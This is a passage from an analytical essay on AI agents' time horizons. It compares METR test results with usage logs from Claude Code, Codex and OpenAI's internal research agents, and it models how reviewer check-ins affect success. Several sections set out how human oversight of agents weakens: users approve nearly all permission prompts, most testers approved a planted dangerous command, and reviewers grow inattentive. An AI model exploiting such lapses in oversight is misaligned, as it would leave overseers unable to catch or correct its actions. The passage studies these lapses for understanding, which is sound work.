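| Sixteen of 30 minutes | 92% | 17.1 | 137 minutes | 75% |

Once a job is split into four pieces, splitting it further barely improves the final result. It mostly reduces the work the agent loses to a failure, and it gives the reviewer more to do. With these numbers, two-hour pieces take the least of the reviewer's time, about an hour and a half instead of eight hours, but about one job in four contains an unnoticed mistake.

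If this agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes each one-hour piece in less than nine minutes. A usage log would contain about nine short turns, even though the whole job is twice as long as the agent's horizon. Short turns can therefore help people get long jobs done.

### Sending work back to an agent that cannot do it

The example assumes that the job divides into equal pieces that fit together afterwards, that the reviewer never rejects good work, and that every failure is equally easy to spot. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is probably the least realistic assumption, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome in both Zhao's analysis and Nguyen and Fithian's.

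At the extreme, the agent might always succeed on 84% of one-hour pieces and never on the rest. An average job would then contain 1.3 pieces that the agent cannot do. A reviewer who catches 80% of failures would keep sending these pieces back until they missed a failure, so the job would succeed only 25% of the time, the same as with no reviewer.

The reviewer does much better by taking over a piece after rejecting it once. If the reviewer completes it correctly in an hour, the whole job succeeds 77% of the time, and the reviewer does about one of the eight hours of work, plus the reviewing. Real agents fall somewhere between the two cases, since some tasks produce mixed results. Check-ins are therefore likely to help more when the reviewer supplies a missing fact or fixes the problem than when they just ask the agent to try again.

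Starting a fresh agent on each piece could also cause harm. *On economics of a s i agents*, a forum post, points out that if the hazard falls during a task, each new agent goes back to the high failure rate at the start. With a k of 0.6, the agent in the example would complete the eight-hour job 35% of the time on its own, while eight fresh agents with no reviewer would get every piece right only 9% of the time. Adding the 80% reviewer raises that 9% to 58%, so the check-ins still help, but less than under a constant hazard. However, Zhao found no sign that the hazard falls within tasks.

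### Success in single requests and in conversations

Anthropic's usage data allow a rough comparison between work with and without human feedback. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of task length and success in real use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company had Claude analyse a million conversations from its chat app, Claude.ai, and a million transcripts from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. All date from November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 was released. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the attempt succeeded.

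API requests succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks under one hour and about 45% on tasks over five hours. Anthropic's fitted line for API success crosses 50% at a task length of roughly 3.5 hours. In chat, where a user can read each answer and ask for changes, success falls more slowly with task length, and the fitted line would reach 50% at roughly 19 hours.

The second figure is more than five times the first. That ratio is close to the one in the example above, where an imperfect reviewer made an agent with a four-hour horizon as reliable as one with a horizon of almost 19 hours. The example's numbers are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that feedback could plausibly produce a difference of this size.

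The data can't show that corrections from users caused the difference in success rates between the chat app and the API, because people chose which tasks to bring. Someone who has seen Claude fail at long reports may stop asking for them, leaving the long tasks it does well. Companies using the API may also have quite different work from people using the app, so success rates could differ even if nobody in the app ever corrected an answer.

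Users' skill adds to the problem. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and get successful responses more often. If they also bring longer tasks, their skill would make length look less harmful than it is. Measuring task length from the conversation could have a similar effect, because a chat that goes well may continue into more work and count as a longer task, while one that goes badly ends early.

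Task length seems to explain only part of the variation in the API success rates. With a half-life of 3.5 hours, an agent should complete about 91% of half-hour tasks and 37% of five-hour tasks, but the reported rates are much closer together, at 60% and 45%. Many short requests evidently fail for reasons other than length, and the way long tasks are selected probably hides some of the decline in success.

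An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning the same tasks to either a single attempt or a conversation. Anthropic counts interventions per session, and OpenAI counts them for successful tasks. These counts show how much people helped, but not whether the agent would have failed without that help.

### When check-ins fail

Some errors aren't visible when a person checks in. Mittal found that mistakes tended to carry through later steps unnoticed, while each of those steps looked normal by itself. If an error in the second of eight pieces is found only at the end, up to seven pieces may need redoing. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own tests may also miss the error, as the hidden cases in OWE-Bench showed. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever an automatic check is easy to run, instead of waiting to see whether the whole task fails.

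Other work is hard to divide, including the tasks behind METR's longest horizons, because METR leaves out tasks that split easily. An agent debugging a complicated system may work for an hour and produce only a better idea of what is wrong. A reviewer could check the agent's reasoning, but would need to understand nearly everything the agent has found out about the system by then.

Handing such a job over in pieces can also lose information. In one of Mittal's experiments, agents did the same number of steps with either their full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. A check-in may therefore cause some of the failures it is meant to catch if it restarts the agent from a brief summary.

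Very small pieces may not be much easier for the agent, because Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates changed little for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time on both 24-minute and three-minute tasks, it would complete eight three-minute tasks without a failure only 43% of the time. Part of a task may behave differently from a separate short task, but this is a reason not to assume that smaller pieces are always safer.

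Finally, the reviewer may stop paying attention. In the eight-piece example, the reviewer sees about five good attempts for every bad one. If the agent's horizon were 24 hours instead of four, there would be about 34 good attempts for every bad one, and the reviewer could easily start approving them without reading closely. Working alone, that agent would complete the eight-hour job 79% of the time. A reviewer who still catches 80% of failures would raise this to 95%, but one who now catches only 50% would raise it to 89%. Both would spend an hour and a half reviewing if they read at the same pace. For someone who can tolerate an occasional failure, checking every piece may no longer be worth the time.

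## Usage logs from coding agents

The published logs of Claude Code all contain mostly short turns and a few very long ones. They come from Anthropic's February study, SWE-chat, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which covers customers of Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of software teams. OpenAI instead estimated how long a person would take to do what Codex users asked for.

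### The longest Claude Code turns

Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

It declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes a rebound after Opus 4.6 came out.

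Anthropic notes that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch, so Anthropic thinks regular users were also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. Jellyfish Research did see a jump. Its 99.9th percentile held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, went above 150 minutes when customers first adopted Opus 4.7, and settled near 90 by late April. The first people to try a new model may also give agents the biggest jobs, which would exaggerate the model's effect.

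| Logs | Median turn | 99.9th percentile | What the clock counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | 42 minutes | Start of work to finish, question or interruption |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 seconds | 55 minutes | User's prompt to agent's response |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes | Whole minutes between human inputs, including idle time |

Jellyfish's turns look longest partly because of how it measures them. It counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so the median can't be lower than one minute. It also counts a turn as lasting until just before the user's next activity, which could include time after the agent had finished. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another had run a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

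### Why most turns are short

Many requests are small. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Another 12.6% concerned git, the tool programmers use to save and share versions of their code, and 12.1% asked for new code. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington collection of Claude Code and Codex logs, the median request led to a single tool call. The average was 8.9, because one request in ten led to 23 or more.

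A session that begins with a large job can also include several small requests. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. A developer might hand over a job that would take a person two hours, then ask for a clearer error message, a renamed button and a saved copy. If the agent spends 15 minutes on the job and 30 seconds on each follow-up, the median turn is 30 seconds, even though the agent spent 15 of its 16.5 minutes on the first turn.

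A 30-second turn could also mean that a fast model finished a substantial job, that a cautious user saw the agent open the wrong file and stopped it, or that the agent stopped to ask a question. Turn length alone can't distinguish these cases, so Anthropic had Claude read samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
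|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
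| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Some of these stops have little to do with the model's capability. For example, an agent may have to ask for the password to a test server, or a user may interrupt because they already have their answer.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked less often than users interrupted it, in about 3% of turns compared with 3.5% to 5.2%. Part of the difference may come from how clarifications were counted. Their example of a clarification is a call to a question tool, and counting only those calls would miss questions that Claude wrote at the end of its replies. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the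 sessions come from the company that makes the logging software.

### A growing user base and an unchanged median

The median turn length can also stay the same while individuals delegate more. Suppose 40% of new users' turns and 60% of experienced users' turns last longer than 45 seconds. If each group produces half of all turns, then half of all turns last longer than 45 seconds, so the median is 45 seconds. A few months later, experienced users are delegating more, and 70% of their turns last longer than 45 seconds. But new users now produce two-thirds of all turns, so the overall share is still 50% and the median hasn't changed.

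These numbers are invented, but both products have grown fast enough for this to happen. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users in June, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

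The mix of tasks also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A change like this could make turns longer or shorter even if users' trust in the agent stayed the same.

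SWE-chat has the clearest case of delegation growing without a longer median turn. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, yet the median Claude Code turn remained about as short as before. Some of the change may come from new participants, since the number of contributing projects more than tripled between April and September.

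An unchanged median can't show that individuals are delegating more, because the median would also stay the same if nobody had changed their habits. To show this, a study has to compare the same people over time, or at least people with different amounts of experience.

### Approvals, interruptions and experience

Anthropic compared newer users with more experienced ones. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, meaning that Claude could act without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

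The two trends are consistent if users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. A user who has to approve each action can refuse it, so they have little need to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the figures this way, and adds that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

However, the comparison doesn't quite show that individual users changed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Almost every user reaches ten sessions, but only the most enthusiastic reach 750, and they may have trusted the agent more from the start.

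Manual approval is also weak evidence that somebody is checking the work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code, but the decline suggests that people stop reading repetitive prompts.

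People pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Similarly, Baumann and colleagues found that the tool call that ends planning and starts the work makes up only 0.1% of calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Someone who reads the plan carefully and then approves everything may supervise better than someone who glances at every command, although a log would record far fewer decisions by the person who read the plan.

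Approval prompts also limited unsupervised work in early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the old default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's definition of a turn doesn't list these prompts as ending one, so a 40-minute turn may include many approvals from a person sitting at the screen.

The February approval figures are now out of date. By June, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and the move to the automatic classifier as the default began in August.

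Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of each session. Better models could explain much of the drop in interventions, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if its users are no more trusting. The intervention average also covers all sessions, so it doesn't show how much help the hardest tasks needed.

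The public logs show no matching decline. In SWE-chat, the shares of turns with clarifications, interruptions and pushback stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. These are rates per turn, so interventions per session could still have changed if sessions got shorter or longer.

### How large Codex requests have become

OpenAI's Codex study used a language model to estimate how long each request would take a person. The sample was 0.1% of the individual accounts whose users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

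The share of active users who made at least one request that would take a person over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests that would take a person more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that 80.6% of users in May made a request that would take a person more than 30 minutes.

These are shares of users, not of requests. A person who asks for one eight-hour job and 200 small fixes in a month counts towards the 25.6%, so the figure is compatible with a median turn of under a minute. The shares could also rise just because people use Codex more often and so have more chances to make a big request.

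More frequent use probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If all users drew their requests independently from the same mix of sizes, making 2.8 times as many requests would raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%. The same increase would raise the eight-hour share only from 2.1% to about 6%, far below the reported 25.6%. Real users differ, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that very large requests became a bigger part of the mix.

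The time estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. When METR checked its own language-model judge against 34 human estimates, the judge was within a factor of two to three on average, with occasional larger errors. If OpenAI's judge has similar errors, some requests rated at eight hours may be three-hour ones. Errors could inflate the top category in particular, because many more requests fall just below a high threshold than above it.

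A quarter of the users sampled in the study had at least once requested work not far below the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6. This weakens the explanation that turns are short because people only give agents small jobs. However, the study measures what people asked for, and a request for eight hours of work may have ended in failure or in a small first version of what the user wanted.

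### Seventy-one agent-hours in a day

Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's Codex agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total had recently averaged about 71 hours.

A total can exceed 24 hours because the study adds up the hours of agents running at the same time. Seventy-one hours could come from three agents running almost around the clock, 20 agents running for about three and a half hours each, or hundreds of short turns. The figure measures how much agent work one person started, but not how long any single run lasted.

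The time measure is generous in that it includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, which may be time spent waiting for a command to finish, though it excludes longer ones. It also counts a whole turn toward the day the turn began, so a ten-hour turn that starts at 11 p.m. adds ten hours to that day.

OpenAI's employees use Codex in parallel far more than its customers do. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of them ran five or more agents at once, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. Among outside users, about two-thirds never had two turns overlap for more than 30 seconds. OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use and runs training sessions on Codex, so customers may have the same models but less time, money or reason to run them in parallel.

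Someone running five agents in parallel can read one agent's result while the other four continue, so each agent may run for an hour without input even though the person is supervising agents all day. A log that records each session separately would make that person look absent most of the time.

### Supervision and output in the longest turns

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision directly, as the percentage of a turn's time in which the user was active. Supervision was low, at 30% or less, in 83% of the longest turns but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Much of this difference arises because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The user may also be watching the screen without typing, and Jellyfish can't distinguish interrupting the agent from adding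 helpful context.

In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. They also averaged 0.178 merged pull requests (changes that a project has accepted). Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive, which is true per turn. But the longest turns probably produced fewer commits per minute, because they produced about 20 times as many commits as turns below the 90th percentile while lasting more than 90 times as long as the median turn.

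An average of 0.404 commits per turn also means that at least 60% of the longest turns produced no commit that Jellyfish could link to them. Some of these turns may have produced useful work that the user committed later or that needed no commit, such as an analysis. In others, the agent may have been stuck or waiting. A long turn is therefore weak evidence that an agent completed a large job on its own.

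In SWE-chat, about 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in users' commits, and 65% did in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may mean better code or less careful users. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 saved lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The true share of wasted work is probably higher, because the logs don't include sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely.

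Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions measures independence by what Claude does and decides between messages rather than by minutes, which depend more on the model's speed. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. According to a classifier, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

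Claude does more work per prompt for people who know the subject. It took about five actions per prompt for users it rated as novices at the task and 12 for experts. Much of that gap comes from differences in the tasks they bring. Among similar sessions, Claude took 9% more actions for each step up the five-level expertise scale, or about 41% more for experts than for novices.

Users with more expertise also got better results. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Those rates are low partly because many sessions leave no hard evidence either way. Novices' sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with about 91% for the others. So the length of work that people can usefully delegate seems to depend partly on how well they can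 describe it and spot mistakes.

Anthropic's turn lengths and its 400,000 sessions come only from interactive use of Claude Code, and OpenAI's run-time figures exclude turns started by scripts. The excluded runs are the most likely to have nobody watching, and Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity on Claude Code. If a company's script starts an agent every night and an engineer reads the results in the morning, the agent may work alone for hours without affecting Anthropic's 99.9th-percentile turn length.

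## Records of agents doing research inside AI companies

Public logs rarely record both how big a job was and whether the agent finished it alone. OpenAI has estimated both for the work its own researchers delegate to agents. It sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, as METR does, and estimates how often agents complete them without help. Among published usage records, these estimates provide the closest check of METR's predictions on real work.

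### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", apparently an AI agent that examines each session and judges the outcome. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain tasks could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can establish the outcome of 60. If 27 of those succeeded, the reported success rate is 45%. But the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 27%, if every uncertain task failed, to 67%, if every one succeeded.

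The remaining tasks are probably not typical of research either. It's much easier to confirm that a repaired program now runs than that an agent has correctly explained a strange experimental result, so the exclusion probably tilts OpenAI's sample towards work with clear results, which METR's tests also favour. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If that is also true of OpenAI's research, the reported success rates are higher than they would be for research as a whole.

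The task lengths are also less certain than METR's, because METR timed people on many of its tasks. As with the Codex requests, errors in the estimates could put some three-hour tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### Success on tasks of two to eight hours

On 18 November, OpenAI published new figures based on an updated method. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

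The table compares these rates with METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The last column gives the success rate on METR's fitted curve for a task in the middle of each band.

| Human task time | OpenAI's agents, March | OpenAI's agents, October | METR's curve, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 61% |

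Even in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded about 25 percentage points less often than METR's curve predicts for an Anthropic model released in February. OpenAI's researchers presumably had stronger models by then, so the gap would probably be wider if both columns described the same model.

Better models may not explain all of the improvement since March. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The success rate would rise if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, and fall if they tried harder jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex customers were requesting much larger jobs during 2026, but a larger job usually falls in a higher band. Larger jobs lower the success rate within a band only if they are harder for agents than other tasks of the same length.

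Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The overall success rate can therefore rise without the agents getting better at either job, because it depends on the mix of tasks. If a quarter of all tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, the overall rate would be about 39%, compared with 52% if half were monitoring.

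OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work and found that research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August, every type had grown, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small share, so the success rates mostly measure how well agents carry out research that people have already chosen.

### When a person steps in

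In the November rates, a task counts as a success only if nobody intervened. If an agent does nearly all of a six-hour job but a researcher has to tell it which of two datasets to use, the researcher may have saved most of a day. The job still lowers the unaided success rate as much as one the agent made no progress on.

This makes the figures easy to misread. The 25% for inference code excludes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in. The summary of Udinmwen's article counts those tasks as failures in its statement that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

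Agents may complete many tasks with help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. If that was also true in October, when the unaided rate was 35%, agents completed at least 70% of these tasks with or without help. The total may be lower, because better models probably need less help and OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

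An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was going to fail. About a fifth of the interruptions in Anthropic's February study had other causes, such as the user already having enough help. A researcher may also correct an agent that would have noticed its own mistake ten minutes later. In METR's tests, the agent has that chance because nobody is there to step in. The same agent can therefore succeed unaided less often in real use than in a test, even on the same tasks.

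OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that definition and still usually need human help with a six-hour task.

The researchers seem to find the agents very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people for the November report. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and people who work at OpenAI may be unusually keen on its products. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". An agent that has poor judgment and often needs correction can still be very useful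 to someone who knows what to ask for.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI's mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures run time. An agent-workday is eight hours of run time, added up across OpenAI's agents. Before June, the agents' total run time was below the total for human work.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. Like the daily totals in the Codex study, this figure includes agents running at the same time, so it doesn't show how long any of them worked alone. In October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 agent-hours, as The Rundown AI reports. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

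These totals also don't show how much human work the agents replaced. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours adds two agent-workdays, even if it spends most of that time waiting between checks. Another agent might finish a day of human work in an hour and add only an eighth of an agent-workday. The growth in monitoring may therefore have raised the total much more than it raised the amount of work done.

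Subagents may also add to the total. eWeek writes that the 3.1 figure includes them, but OpenAI's report explicitly includes them only in its count of agents running at the same time. If the total does include them, a main agent that waits an hour while three subagents work could add four agent-hours.

### The 33-fold gap

Naam argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam's evidence is that, for the same models, 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results.

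Naam also compares both companies with the best model available anywhere on 1 September. That model's estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This difference is too small to rank the companies, since their staff may delegate different work and judge success differently.

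Only some of the numbers in this comparison come from watching agents work.

| 80% horizon | Length | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | About 12 minutes | Records of real work, with estimated human times |
| Google, internal | About 9 minutes | Records of real work |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes | METR's tests |
| Models matched to each company | Roughly 6 to 7 hours | Converted from an index of benchmark scores |
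| Best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours | Converted from the same index |

The matched figure is approximate. It comes from multiplying the internal horizons by 33 and 41, on the assumption that Naam used the same internal horizons in both comparisons. If so, the roughly fourfold increase from 33 to 133 comes from switching to the best model anywhere rather than from the difference between tests and real work.

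OpenAI's 12-minute figure is broadly consistent with its published success rates. Fitting METR's curve to the two October rates, 46% and 35%, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But this extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, so small errors in the rates could change the result a lot.

METR measured 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, about six times OpenAI's internal horizon. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on converting benchmark scores into hours. Newer models have almost certainly improved on Opus 4.6, so a sixfold gap is probably too small for a fair comparison, but no direct measurement supports a 33-fold one.

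### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the index may be a poor stand-in for METR's test, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks are impossible.

Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours assumes that the index stays related to METR's horizons in the same way beyond the range METR can measure reliably. Naam's essay also makes a comparison without the index, in which the horizons in the original *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress, are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. This is a good argument against the scenario, but it can't support the 33-fold figure, because the scenario is a forecast and not a measurement of any model.

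Anthropic's lead could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, because that comparison already matches the models.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR's tasks are supposed to contain everything the agent needs, but a researcher may ask an agent to analyze data that nobody saved. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a β of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, an agent with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes on possible tasks would appear to have a horizon of only 12 minutes. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on 80% of tasks of any length.

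The 15% is made up for illustration, but tasks in which a person steps in for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability have the same effect. They could also keep the measured horizon low while agents improve. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and such interventions might be part of the reason.

Impossible tasks affect a comparison at 50% success less. In the same example, they would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, less than a fifth of METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6. So agents probably perform worse on OpenAI's research than in METR's tests, even if the 80% figures exaggerate the difference.

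METR and OpenAI may also be basing their task times on different kinds of people. METR's times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. OpenAI says only that its task lengths are estimates of how long a human would take. If those estimates are closer to what OpenAI's own researchers would need, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer between one hour and 3 hours 36 minutes. That alone could account for the difference between OpenAI's internal horizon and the 70 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.6, and for much of the 33-fold gap. By comparison, the largest systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would reduce the gap only to about 14-fold.

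The ratio is also unstable because the internal horizons are so short. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks are about equally hard for an AI whether they take humans 2 minutes or 30. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a tiny change in success rates could move the internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30, or down to 2. The 33-fold gap would then become about 13-fold or 200-fold.

Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep success rates down and make the trend look slower than it is. This could also lower the October figures if the newly delegated tasks are unusually messy for their length. But researchers also hold back work they expect agents to do badly, so the agents' success rate would probably be lower on all of OpenAI's research than on the tasks researchers delegate.

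METR's newer tests give Naam's main argument some support. Kinniment and colleagues say that results on METR's more expensive tasks are closer to OpenAI's internal results. Nobody helps the agent in these tests, so researchers' interventions can't explain the low scores, and at least part of the gap probably comes from the work itself. Naam seems to be right that the standard charts overstate how well agents do on real research, but 33 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

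### What METR could say about Anthropic

Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's closest measure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which, according to The Rundown AI, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

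Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of delegated tasks of a certain length. If a company's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half alone, agents would have done 23% of all the work without help. Anthropic's measure also includes supervised work, so a task could count as led by Claude even if a person corrected Claude several times.

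METR had a much closer look at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

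METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

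The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is roughly right, agents can speed up research a good deal even if they often need help. A team could get more done by giving agents hundreds of short jobs and correcting them often, without leaving any agent to work alone for an afternoon. METR's estimate therefore can't be converted into a time horizon, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a 12-minute horizon that agents contribute little.

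Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could discuss. Mowshowitz thinks the full case is stronger than the public report shows. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

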